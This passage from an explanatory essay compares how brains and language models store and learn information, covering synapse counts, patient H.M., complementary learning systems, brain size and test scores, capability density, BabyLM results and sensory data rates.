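A model also learns a fact only if it appears often enough in the training text, and some facts about famous subjects don't. For well-known institutions and places, the models got names right 73 percent of the time but founding years only 47 percent. For obscure ones, the figures were 30 and 26 percent. Texts that mention a famous bridge usually name it but rarely give the year it opened. Letting models reason before answering raised scores by an average of only 2.3 points, presumably because reasoning can help a model retrieve stored facts but can't add missing ones.

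Li also used the trend to estimate the size of models whose developers do not disclose it. The highest estimate was about 5.3 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 Pro, with a 90 percent range of 1.7 to 17 trillion. Models that often decline to answer, such as the later versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, score lower than their knowledge warrants, so the method underestimates their size.

Neither study gave people the same questions, but the estimates in bits can be compared. Allen-Zhu and Li measured 2 bits of facts per parameter in small models. At that rate, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would store 5.6 trillion bits, or 5,600 times Landauer's total. If junk in the training data cut that by a factor of 20, as in their worst case, the model would still store 280 times Landauer's total.

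Language models' far wider reading can explain why they outscore people on tests of general knowledge, even if their capacity is no greater. People take in perhaps 10 bits per second, too little to learn that many facts even with unlimited storage, so their low scores are weak evidence that the brain lacks capacity.

People also forget most of what they do take in, which a shortage of input doesn't explain. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* mentions that many people cannot say which way Lincoln faces on the penny, a coin they have seen thousands of times. Later memories may overwrite such details, or the brain may never store details it has no use for.

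### Whether synapses hold memories

All these comparisons assume that the brain stores what it learns in its synapses. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, doubts this, citing objections compiled by the psychologist Samuel Gershman. Two neurons must fire within 40 to 60 milliseconds of each other to change the synapse between them, yet animals can associate events that are hours apart. Fruit fly larvae that learn to avoid a smell remember it as adults, although the relevant synapses are dismantled during metamorphosis. Cook proposes that lasting memories are stored in patterns of gene activity in each cell's nucleus.

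If he is right, the number of synapses has little bearing on how much a person can remember. But information would need a route from the synapses to the nucleus, and a way back fast enough for people to recall something within a second. Cook acknowledges that these missing links have kept similar ideas from gaining wide acceptance. The objections to synaptic storage show that synapses may not hold all of a person's memories, but they don't include an estimate of how much the alternative could store.

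### Patient H.M.

Scientists have learned more about which parts of the brain store what by studying memory disorders. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy. Scientists called him H.M. until he died in 2008, when they released his name, Henry Molaison.

The operation reduced his seizures but left him unable to form lasting memories of new events. He could follow a conversation and keep a number in mind by repeating it, but he forgot both once his attention shifted. He did not recognize researchers who had worked with him for years. He also lost memories from the years just before the operation, but kept older ones, including those from his childhood. He kept his vocabulary, and his intelligence test scores did not fall.

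The psychologist Brenda Milner found that he could still learn skills. She had him trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. His tracing improved over three days of practice, although each day he had no memory of doing it before. He also learned a few facts over the years. For example, he could draw the floor plan of a house he had moved into after the operation.

His case shows that old knowledge does not depend on the hippocampus and that skills can form without it. He lost the ability to store a single event or fact quickly. His brain damage extended beyond the hippocampus, but other patients with similar damage show the same broad pattern.

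### Fast and slow learning

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain might need two kinds of memory, which they called *complementary learning systems*, because a single network overwrites old knowledge when it learns new things one after another.

They showed this with a small artificial network that had learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly and a salmon can swim. They then taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly. Training on the penguin alone worked quickly but damaged what the network knew about other animals. When they mixed the penguin in with the old examples, the network learned it more slowly and kept its earlier knowledge.

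The damage happens because the network represents similar things with overlapping sets of units. Because of this overlap, whatever the network learns about robins also applies in part to canaries, but a large change for one animal affects all the similar ones. A network that generalizes well therefore has to learn in small steps, from examples in mixed order.

The theory assigns this slow learning to the neocortex. The hippocampus learns quickly and avoids interference by using a small, distinct set of neurons for each event. If 30 percent of neurons respond to each event, two unrelated events share about 30 percent of their active neurons, so storing one disturbs the other. If only 1 percent respond, the overlap is about 1 percent. The hippocampus later replays its memories, mixed with older ones, which gradually trains the neocortex. This explains why H.M. lost recent memories but kept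 older ones, which the neocortex had already learned.

The slow store, the neocortex, contains nearly all the connections. The human hippocampus, the fast store, has a few tens of millions of neurons. Even with 10,000 synapses each, they would have well under a trillion, less than 1 percent of the neocortex's 150 trillion.

### Living without a cerebellum

The cerebellum holds 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so a comparison based on neuron counts would mostly reflect the cerebellum. It is best known for making movements smooth and accurate by correcting errors in their timing and force. It also plays some part in thinking, and Zheng and Meister note that some of its compartments connect to the prefrontal cortex instead of the motor cortex.

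A few people are born without a cerebellum. In 2014 Chinese doctors described a 24-year-old woman who went to hospital with dizziness and nausea. A scan showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She had not spoken intelligibly until she was six or walked without help until she was seven, and her speech was still slightly slurred and her walk unsteady. But she understood what people said to her, and she had married and had a daughter.

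A woman who grew up without a cerebellum lacked about 80 percent of the usual number of neurons, yet her knowledge of language and of the world was largely intact. The rest of her brain may have taken over some of the cerebellum's work as she grew up, and adults who suddenly damage theirs usually have worse symptoms. Still, most of what people know evidently does not need the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons. Excluding them from a count of the brain's connections removes only about 6 trillion synapses.

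### Weights, context and files

A language model also keeps information in more than one place. Besides its weights, it has a *context window*, the text it can consult while answering, such as the conversation so far. Many models can write notes to files or search documents, and read what they need into the context window.

A language model's weights are its closest counterpart to the neocortex. Both learn slowly from many examples and store facts and general skills in the same connections.

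The context window has no exact counterpart in human memory. It can take in a new fact after a single exposure without overwriting anything else, as the hippocampus can. Its contents are available at once, like the few items a person can keep in mind, and disappear when the conversation ends. It holds far more than human short-term memory, and more exactly. At 1 bit per character and about four characters per token, a million tokens of English contain 4 million bits. At Landauer's rate of 2 bits per second, a person would need about 35 days of waking hours to remember that much.

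Like H.M., a model whose weights no longer change has a large store of old knowledge and can follow a long conversation, but forgets the conversation afterwards. H.M. could still acquire skills through practice, because his neocortex and other regions went on learning. The model cannot, and text in its context window passes into the weights only if the developer trains the model again. Files partly make up for this, as a diary would for a patient with amnesia.

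A test of factual recall that compares the brain's synapses with a model's weights should therefore bar both people and models from using notes or search engines. Li's questions met this condition because the models had to answer from what they had stored.

### Which synapses to compare with weights

The right figure for total storage is the whole neocortex's 150 trillion synapses, but much of the neocortex does work that a language model doesn't do. Vision takes up roughly 30 percent of it and hearing about 7 percent. With touch and movement, the sensory and motor areas might make up half. Without them, about 75 trillion synapses remain, or 27 times the 2.8 trillion parameters of the mid-sized model used earlier.

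A much narrower count would include only the two classic language regions, Broca's and Wernicke's areas. They cover about three of the roughly 50 areas into which anatomists divide the cortex, or about 6 percent. That gives 9 trillion synapses, only three times the model's size and slightly fewer than the estimated ten trillion parameters of the largest models.

The narrow count is too low because those regions do not hold everything a person knows. People with semantic dementia, a disease that destroys the front of the temporal lobes, gradually forget what words mean and what objects are, while their speech stays fluent. A language model's weights contain that knowledge as well as grammar. Excluding all the visual areas may also make the count too low, since many current models interpret images and these areas hold part of what people know about how things look.

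About 75 trillion synapses is therefore the fairest number to compare with a language model's weights when the question is about language and knowledge. This estimate relies on a rough division of the cortex and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It would be about 7.5 times the parameter count of a model with ten trillion parameters.

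## Brains of different sizes and models of different sizes

The argument from size assumes that a network with more connections has more capacity. Comparing a brain with a language model is a poor test of this assumption, because the two differ in many other ways. Comparisons among people, among species and among language models hold more things fixed. In all of them, size predicts ability to some degree when systems share a design, but poorly when their designs differ.

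### Brain volume and test scores

Magnetic resonance scans can measure the volume of a living person's whole brain, but nobody can count its synapses. Since the early 1990s, researchers have compared brain volume with intelligence test scores and reported the correlation, r, which is 0 when two quantities are unrelated and 1 when they rise together in a straight line.

The first such study, of healthy men, found a correlation of 0.51, but later estimates were smaller. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, report that a pooled analysis in 2005 gave 0.33 and a larger one in 2015 gave 0.24. Their own analysis of 86 studies and more than 26,000 people also gave 0.24. When they recalculated the result under many reasonable choices about which studies to include and how to combine them, the estimates ranged from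 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters were no higher than 0.26. Selective reporting had probably inflated the figures somewhat.

*Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of 0.276 between brain volume and general ability, measured with four tests, in one large sample of British adults aged 44 to 81. Earlier work on the same project had found only 0.18 to 0.19 using one short reasoning test. A single short test measures ability less reliably, which lowers the correlation. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a 2021 review, cites an estimate of 0.39 from studies of healthy adults that used better tests.

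A correlation of 0.24 means that volume accounts for 0.24², or about 6 percent, of the variation in scores. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger score 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points higher on average. Among people with the same brain volume, scores would still have a standard deviation of 14.6 points. Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, concludes that size differences among living people seem to have no functional significance, because people of similar ability can have very different brains. That conclusion is too strong, because there would be many such people even if size and ability were weakly linked.

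The link between brain size and test scores could come from something else that affects both, such as a prosperous childhood. Comparing siblings removes much of this problem because they usually grow up in the same home. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier studies with fewer than 100 people had found no tendency for the sibling with the larger brain to score higher. With a sample of 1,022, it found a highly significant correlation within families. Genes also play a part. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* (2020) found a genetic correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence, and the 92 genes linked to both act mainly on cell growth.

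Even within our species, though, the relation breaks down between groups. Men's brains are larger than women's by about 1.41 standard deviations. If the slope that Cox and colleagues found held between the sexes, men would score

1.41 × 0.276 × 15 ≈ 5.8 points

higher on average. In fact the sexes differ little or not at all in average scores. The 2021 review suggests that differences in structure, function and connectivity compensate for the difference in volume.

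Volume is also only a rough stand-in for the number of connections, since it includes white matter, blood vessels and supporting cells. If volume had a correlation of 0.5 with the number of synapses, and were related to scores only through them, the correlation between synapses and scores would be 0.24 / 0.5, or 0.48. The true figure is unknown and might be much lower. Cox and colleagues mention evidence that people with sparser, better-organized dendrites tend to score higher than their volume of grey matter would suggest, which counts against the idea that more connections are better.

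### Fewer synapses, more ability

The number of synapses in a person's brain also changes over a lifetime. The 1979 study *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex*, by the neurologist Peter Huttenlocher, counted synapses in one layer of frontal cortex from 21 people, from newborns to a 90-year-old. Newborns already had about the adult density. Density peaked at one to two years of age, fell to two-thirds of that peak by about 16 and then stayed level into the seventies. Despite this loss, which neuroscientists call *synaptic pruning*, a 16-year-old can read, argue and do algebra.

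The total number of synapses probably peaks later than their density, because the brain is still growing. According to Mahon, the brain reaches half its adult size by the end of the first year and its full size by five or six. If the cortex grows at the same pace, a one-year-old, with 1.5 times the adult density and half the adult size, has 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times as many synapses as an adult. A six-year-old has more than an adult, because the brain is full-sized and the density is still above the adult level. Most of the loss in total number would then happen during the school years.

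The loss of synapses during childhood does not refute the premise that more connections give more capacity, because an older child has also had more time to learn. Pruning can even store information. If the brain keeps two out of every three synapses, the choice of which to keep carries up to 0.92 bits per original synapse, or 1.4 bits per surviving synapse. For 150 trillion surviving synapses, that is at most about 26 terabytes. The real figure is lower to the extent that synapses disappear by chance or by a fixed plan. Still, the number of synapses alone is a poor measure of what a person can do at a given age.

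When severe epilepsy starts in one half of a child's brain and drugs don't control it, surgeons sometimes remove that half of the cortex or cut its links to the rest. The child is left with roughly 75 trillion neocortical synapses. The operation leaves one hand weak and takes away half of the field of view. Yet most of these children can walk, and many talk, read and go to school, including some who have lost the left hemisphere, which handles most language in most people. Adults who have large strokes in the left hemisphere often never speak fluently again.

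Doctors at Johns Hopkins followed 71 such children and reported in 2004 that their test scores typically changed little in the five years or so after surgery. The disease that led to the operation mattered more, and children whose cortex had formed abnormally before birth did worst. These results don't show that half a brain is as good as a whole one, because many of the children scored well below average before the operation, and the diseased half may have been contributing little or disrupting the healthy one. But a single hemisphere evidently has room for a language and an ordinary education, which is unsurprising if people retain less than a ten-thousandth of what their synapses could hold.

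### Species

Brain weight is a poor guide to ability across species. Mahon lists brain weights of up to 9.2 kilograms for sperm whales, up to 6 for elephants and about 1.4 for people. Gorillas and oxen behave very differently, though both have brains of around 500 grams.

One response is to allow for body size, on the theory that a large body needs a large brain just to run it. A simple ratio fails, since the brain is about 2 percent of a person's body weight but can be 10 percent of a shrew's. Biologists therefore use the *encephalization quotient*, or EQ, which divides an animal's brain weight by the weight expected for its body:

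EQ = brain weight / (k × body weightᵃ)

The constants k and a come from a fit across species. Published values of a run from about 0.55 to 0.8, and the choice greatly affects EQ. A person's brain and body each weigh about 2,800 times as much as a mouse's (1,400 grams against 0.5 for the brain, 70 kilograms against 25 grams for the body). The human EQ is therefore 2,800^(1−a) times the mouse's, which is 36 times if a is 0.55 and 5 times if a is 0.8. Humans have the highest EQ either way, at 6 or 7 on the usual scale. But capuchin monkeys score 2.4 to 4.8 and chimpanzees and gorillas only 1.5 to 3, although many researchers consider the apes more capable.

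Neuron counts do better if they leave out the cerebellum. Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the 86 billion that the same method gave for people, but about 98 percent of them were in the cerebellum. The elephant's cortex had only 5.6 billion, fewer than the 7.4 billion that Pittella cites for a chimpanzee and well below the human averages of 10 to 21 billion. The chimpanzee figure comes from a single female, and the lowest human average is only 1.4 times as high.

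The number of neurons in a brain depends on the kind of animal as well as the brain's size. In rodents, neurons get larger as brains get larger, so the number of neurons grows more slowly than the brain does. In primates, neurons stay about the same size. By Herculano-Houzel's estimate, a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons, the human number, would weigh around 35 kilograms. Birds pack neurons more tightly than primates do. A blue-and-yellow macaw's brain weighs about 21 grams and has about 1.9 billion neurons in the pallium, the region that corresponds to the mammalian cortex. A rhesus macaque has 1.7 billion in its cortex, in a brain four times as heavy. This may help explain how crows and parrots solve puzzles that many larger animals can't.

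In the best-known test of which brain measure predicts ability, published in 2014, researchers gave 36 species two tasks that required self-control. In one, an animal had to reach around a clear cylinder to get food instead of grabbing at it through the wall. Total brain size predicted success better than brain size relative to body size. Herculano-Houzel later argued that the number of cortical neurons fits the results better than either. In a separate study, ravens matched great apes on the cylinder task. But the task measures one narrow skill, and an animal's earlier experience with transparent objects can affect its score.

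Whales are the main problem for ranking species by their number of cortical neurons. Using stereology, a 2014 study found about 37 billion neocortical neurons in the long-finned pilot whale, compared with roughly 20 billion in people by the same method. If that is right, either pilot whales have abilities that nobody has detected or the number of cortical neurons does not rank species reliably. Herculano-Houzel doubts the count, because extrapolating from the whales' hoofed relatives gives only a few billion. Neither whale estimate deserves much weight until someone applies both methods to the same whale brains.

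Fossils raise a similar difficulty. *Homo floresiensis*, a human relative about a metre tall, lived on an Indonesian island until some 50,000 years ago. Its brain was around 430 cubic centimetres, close to a chimpanzee's, but according to Mahon the species could make sophisticated tools. Its neurons left no trace, so nobody can tell whether it had more of them than a chimpanzee or used a similar number better.

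The number of cortical neurons seems to be the best predictor of ability across species, but the evidence is thin. It also doesn't measure the number of connections, since a mouse neuron can have several times as many synapses as the corresponding primate neuron. Nobody has counted synapses in enough species to test directly whether more connections give more capacity.

### Language models

Researchers can test the premise more cleanly on language models because they know exactly how many parameters many of them have. Among models built the same way at about the same time, larger ones do better. But newer, smaller models often do better than older, larger ones. Mistral-7B, with about 7 billion parameters, came out in September 2023. Four months later, MiniCPM-2.4B matched or beat it with about a third as many.

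Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this trend by asking how large a model of one fixed design would have to be to match a given model:

1. They trained six small models of one design, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, on varying amounts of text, and fitted a formula for how the error falls with size and data.
2. They added larger published models to find how scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming rise as the error falls.
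3. For any other model, they worked backwards from its score to the number of parameters that the reference design would need after training on a trillion tokens.
4. They divided that number by the model's real size to get its *capability density*. A model with 2.4 billion parameters that performs like a 7-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.9.

Across 29 models, the highest density followed

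ln ρ = 0.007t + B,

where ρ is density, t is the date in days and B is a constant. It therefore doubled every ln 2 / 0.007 ≈ 99 days, or 3.3 months. At that pace, a model could match one from a year earlier with about a twelfth of the parameters.

Part of that gain has little to do with how well a design uses its parameters. The reference model is always trained on a trillion tokens, so a model trained on ten trillion looks denser partly because it had more training data. Developers can also raise a model's measured density by training it on material that resembles the tests. Xiao and colleagues found that shrinking an existing model, by deleting connections or by training a small model to copy it, usually gave a lower density than the original had. The improvement came mostly from training new models better.

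Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains from better text and better model design separately. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. With the 2025 text, a model needed a twelfth of the computation to reach the same score as with the 2019 text. The newer recipes cut computation by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut computation by a factor of about 44. These are reductions in computation, not in parameters, and Patel and Han suspect that clean text matters less to large models, which have room to absorb more low-quality text.

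Size and method are also hard to separate completely, because some methods are only worth using in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers in which the mixture-of-experts design might save a tenth of the computation in a small training run and three-quarters in a very large one. So a large model may be better partly because its size makes a better design worth using.

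Training after the text-prediction stage widens the differences further. In *reinforcement learning*, a program rewards a model for good answers, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems, and adjusts its parameters to make such answers more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that a model's loss on ordinary text does not depend on this stage. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of the post on the Japanese site oaoage, reports that three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general ability. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then the company's largest model, predicted text better than o3, with a loss of about 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on the index while o3 scored 149.

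Anthropic also says that much of its recent progress came from better methods. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, points out that the largest models may still have used more. The models' sizes can't be determined from this figure alone, because training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so 10²⁶ operations could train 100 billion active parameters on 167 trillion tokens, or a trillion on 17 trillion.

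Recall of facts is the exception. If the density trend had applied to Li's questions about obscure facts, the share answered correctly at a given model size would have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month, but the measured rise was a statistically insignificant 0.13. Li argues that better training can find shorter ways to encode skills such as reasoning because they follow rules. The year a minor museum opened follows no rule, and storing it takes about 9 bits even if it is known to fall within the last 500 years. Parameter counts therefore remain a good guide to factual storage across several generations of language models, all of which learned by backpropagation from large amounts of text.

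## People and models learning from limited data

In June 2026, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel estimated that frontier language models train on close to a million times as many tokens as a person hears and reads by adulthood. He assumed that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to roughly 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, so the ratio is at least 50,000.

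Published figures give a ratio nearer the low end. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* lists 14.8 trillion training tokens for the model DeepSeek-V3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. These totals are 74,000 and 200,000 times a person's 200 million.

Frank (2023) estimates in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* that children hear between 100,000 and about a million words a month, or 6 million to 60 million by age five. A 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week might have reached 400 million. Frank's comparison models were trained on 500 billion to a trillion tokens, three to five orders of magnitude more. Children near the low end of Frank's range can still learn the rules of a new board game at school, so people apparently need fewer words than most of them get.

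These ratios don't measure sample efficiency, because a person and a model don't end up with the same knowledge and abilities. A fairer test would be to train a model on about as many words as a child hears and measure what it can do.

### The BabyLM competitions

Researchers from universities and companies have run the BabyLM Challenge, a test of how well language models learn from limited data, every year since 2023. In the main track, entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, the organizers' round figure for what a child has heard by about 13. A smaller track allows 10 million. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard collection of text for the fourth contest, which has 28 million words of conversations with young children, 26 million of children's stories, 22 million of film subtitles, 15 million of simplified Wikipedia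 and 8 million of other recorded dialogue. Entrants may use other text if they stay within the limit.

Most models train on the text several times. Since 2025, the rules have capped training in the main track at a billion words, counting repeats, which is ten passes over the full collection. The organizers justify the repetition by saying that people can return to their memories, but a child hears most sentences only once.

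The best-known test of the resulting models, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing scores 50 percent, and individual people score close to 90. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), which reviews the contests and related experiments, reports best scores of 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. Both came from GPT-BERT, which learns to fill in blanks as well as to predict the next token. GPT-2, which learns only to predict the next token, reached 75 percent after 100 million words.

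A model can learn a good deal of basic grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, and training on far more text adds little to its score on this test. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the small models scored about as well on the test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

Rarer constructions are much harder for models trained on limited data. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who moved the first one would say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Models trained only on transcripts of conversations with children failed to follow the main-clause rule. On a separate test of rarer constructions, GPT-2 scored 65 percent after training on 10 million words. It was barely better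 than chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help. Bazin and colleagues note that by age five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process sentences much as adults do.

The small models also can't reliably learn *in context*, which means using an example or instruction in the text they are reading, with no change to their parameters. Charpentier and colleagues had to give up a plan to replace some of their tests with plain written instructions for this reason. They cite a finding that the circuits a model needs for learning in context develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. That is roughly 20 to 40 times the contest's limit, so the shortfall for this ability is large but much smaller than the ratio of 200,000 suggests.

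Progress has slowed in places. In the main track of the 2025 contest, the best new entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, below the 63.0 reached by the previous year's winner when retrained under the new limit on repetition. A model that scores well may still not learn as a child does. *Architecture- and data-constrained LLMs don't produce childlike language* describes an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce children's typical mistakes by restricting GPT-2's design and data.

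### Conversation and company

Frank offers three explanations for why children need so few words. They may inherit knowledge or a brain structure that speeds up learning, they see and touch what the words refer to, and they learn in conversation with people who adapt to them. BabyLM entrants have tried simple versions of the last two, with little success.

Training models on text that resembles what children hear made no consistent difference. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on as much Wikipedia text. In the 2025 contest, entrants could also train on captioned pictures or have a larger model grade and correct their model's writing. The only entry that used pictures scored below the organizers' baselines. The best entry that used a larger model averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, barely above its baseline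 of 54.1 and below the best text-only entries. Choshen and colleagues ended the separate tracks for 2026, partly because too few people had entered them.

This is weak evidence against Frank's explanations, because a caption under a photograph has little in common with a parent who sees which dog a child is pointing at and names it. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, presents the psychologist Caroline Rowland's account of how children learn language. It treats this kind of active, social learning as the main difference between children and machines, and includes the estimate that a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years.

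The evidence is better that seeing helps with words for visible things. Scientific American describes a model that learned words from 61 hours of video recorded by a camera on one small child's head, along with what people said around him. The model learned to place an image and the words that go with it close together in a shared mathematical space. Sixty-one hours is less than a week of waking life, but matching nouns to pictures is only a small part of language.

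### Counting what the senses take in

Words are a small part of what a person takes in. If all sensory input is counted, a child may get more data than a language model.

*On the efficiency of human intelligence* calculates how fast the senses must deliver data for a young child to have received more than a language model does in training. An early Llama model with 65 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 22.4 trillion bits at 16 bits per token. At 12 waking hours a day, a three-year-old has been awake for 47 million seconds. The child has therefore received more data than the model if the senses deliver more than 474,000 bits per second.

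The eyes alone deliver much more than that. The AI researcher Yann LeCun calculated in 2024 that a four-year-old has received about 57 times as much data through the eyes as a language model gets from its training text. He assumed that each fibre of the optic nerve carries 80 bits per second. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* lowers this to 10, an average based on recordings from guinea pig retinas. It also counts the second eye as adding only a fifth to what the first one sees, because the two views overlap. An eye has about a million fibres, so the rate is

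1,000,000 × 10 × 1.2 = 12 million bits per second.

At 12 million bits per second, a child receives 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 300 terabytes, over the 200 million seconds they are awake before turning 12. That is about 15 times as much as a large text collection of 40 trillion tokens, which contains about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits at 4 bits per token.

Most of the data from the eyes is repetition. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 720 million bits and learns almost nothing. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* replies that text is repetitive too, since people write about the same subjects day after day. But the figure of 4 bits per token already allows for how predictable English is, while the figure for the eyes allows only for the retina's compression, so it still counts the repetition in a room that looks much the same from one minute to the next.

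Nobody has measured how much of the visual stream is useful. Patel guesses that all the senses supply a person with tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. Another approach is to count only the information people can take in and act on, which Zheng and Meister estimate at about 10 bits per second. The table compares these estimates with a text collection of 40 trillion tokens.

| What is counted | Person | Model's text | Who gets more |
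|---|---|---|---|
| Words heard and read, to adulthood | 200 million tokens | 40 trillion tokens | Model, 200,000 times |
| All the senses, Patel's guess, to adulthood | 10 billion to 1 trillion tokens | 40 trillion tokens | Model, 40 to 4,000 times |
| Signals from the eyes, to age 12 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | Person, 15 times |
| Information acted on at 10 bits per second, to age 18 | 3.8 × 10⁹ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | Model, 42,000 times |

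The answer changes by a factor of more than half a million between the last two rows, so what is counted matters more than any measurement error. The model's column also leaves out the images and video that many current models train on, as Byrnes points out in his comments under the post.

### Blind and deaf people

Byrnes notes that people blind from birth, and even deafblind people, are about as competent as everyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. Their competence despite receiving much less sensory data suggests that the quantity of such data doesn't explain human intelligence.

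How much this proves depends on how much data the other senses supply. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that more than 99 percent of sensory data is visual. A blind 12-year-old would then have received at most about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits, a seventh of what the text collection contains. According to the post he was commenting on, hearing, touch, balance and the sense of where one's limbs are might together supply about as much data as vision, in which case the blind child would still have received far more raw bits than the model. On either estimate, blind people lose about half or more of the total with no general loss of intelligence, so raw bits are a poor measure of what a mind needs.

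Patel similarly argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens and are just as intelligent. If anything, that widens the gap between the number of words people and models learn from. But language of some kind does seem to be necessary, since deaf children who encounter no sign language in their early years often have lasting trouble with grammar. Blind and deaf people also still move, touch things and deal with other people all day, which a model reading text never does. Their example is evidence against the quantity of sensory data as the explanation for how people learn from fewer words, but the experience people get by acting in the world could still explain it.

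### What people already know

In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, measured how much people's earlier knowledge speeds up their learning. They built a simple video game with platforms, ladders, a key and a door, and then removed the cues that people rely on:

- They drew meaningful objects as plain blocks, so that a spike no longer looked dangerous.
- They added blocks that did nothing, so that useful objects no longer stood out.
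- They filled the background with textures that hid which surfaces a player could stand on or climb.
- They made things that worked the same way look different.
- They turned the game on its side, so that gravity pulled the wrong way.

Several of these changes slowed people substantially. Hiding the main visual cues to objects all at once raised the time people took to finish the game from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorizing moves.

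In the study, the researchers tested their learning program on a smaller version of the game. It did about as well without the first three kinds of cue, but it slowed down when similar things stopped looking similar. Slashdot's summary, *Why Humans Learn Faster Than AI*, is nearly right that machines "plod along in exactly the same way" when the familiar cues disappear.

The experiment shows that much of people's speed in learning a new game comes from prior knowledge, but it doesn't show where they got it. Even the hardest version left people with their ordinary vision, sense of direction and expectation that objects stay where they are, so the slowdown understates how much prior knowledge helps. A commenter under *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* cites a program that learned simple video games nearly as fast as people do after researchers wrote general human assumptions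 about objects, physics and goals into it by hand. Another commenter objected that the program was not a neural network, so its results are weak evidence about how neural networks learn.

A trained language model also starts with a great deal of knowledge. It can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software correctly after reading the instructions once. The post points out that the same design looks very inefficient at learning without that training.

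But models still need a lot of data to learn skills that outlast the conversation. Patel points out that an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, while developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples and grading rules for each skill they want a model to have. A model practising by trial and error may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. This is Patel's best reply to the argument from prior knowledge, since these models have already read trillions of tokens. The comparison would be closer if the person also had to reach expert reliability, which takes people years of practice.

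### What evolution can pass on

Some of what people know before they start learning might come from evolution, which has acted on countless animals over hundreds of millions of years. On this view, a child is like a model that has already had its main training.

A child inherits the results of evolution through the genome and whatever else the egg contributes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each can be one of four, so it holds 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes uses a whole byte for each base pair.) Storing one bit for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times as much. The genome also has to describe the rest of the body, and only 1 to 2 percent of it codes for proteins.

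A child therefore can't inherit the strengths of its synapses the way a copy of a language model inherits its parameters, and it can't inherit a particular language either. *AI Learning Efficiency*, which argues against the idea of pretraining by evolution, notes that genes don't vary with the language a person speaks, so anything linguistic in them would have to apply to every language.

The genome can still hold a great deal that makes learning faster. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that animals learn quickly because they are born with highly structured wiring. The genome is too small to list every connection, a limit he calls the "genomic bottleneck", so it has to specify rules for making them. A rule such as "connect each cell to its ten nearest neighbours" stays the same length however many cells there are. Zador also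 claims that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning, which is easier to accept for a foal standing up within hours of birth than for a person learning algebra.

Kotar and Tuckute (2025), in *Model Connectomes*, tried out inherited wiring on a language model:

1. They trained a network with 124 million weights on 4 billion tokens.
2. They deleted the weakest 20 percent of the weights in each layer. They reset the others to one of two values, 0.02 or −0.02, keeping only whether each had been positive or negative.
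3. They repeated this over six generations, until about a quarter of the connections remained.
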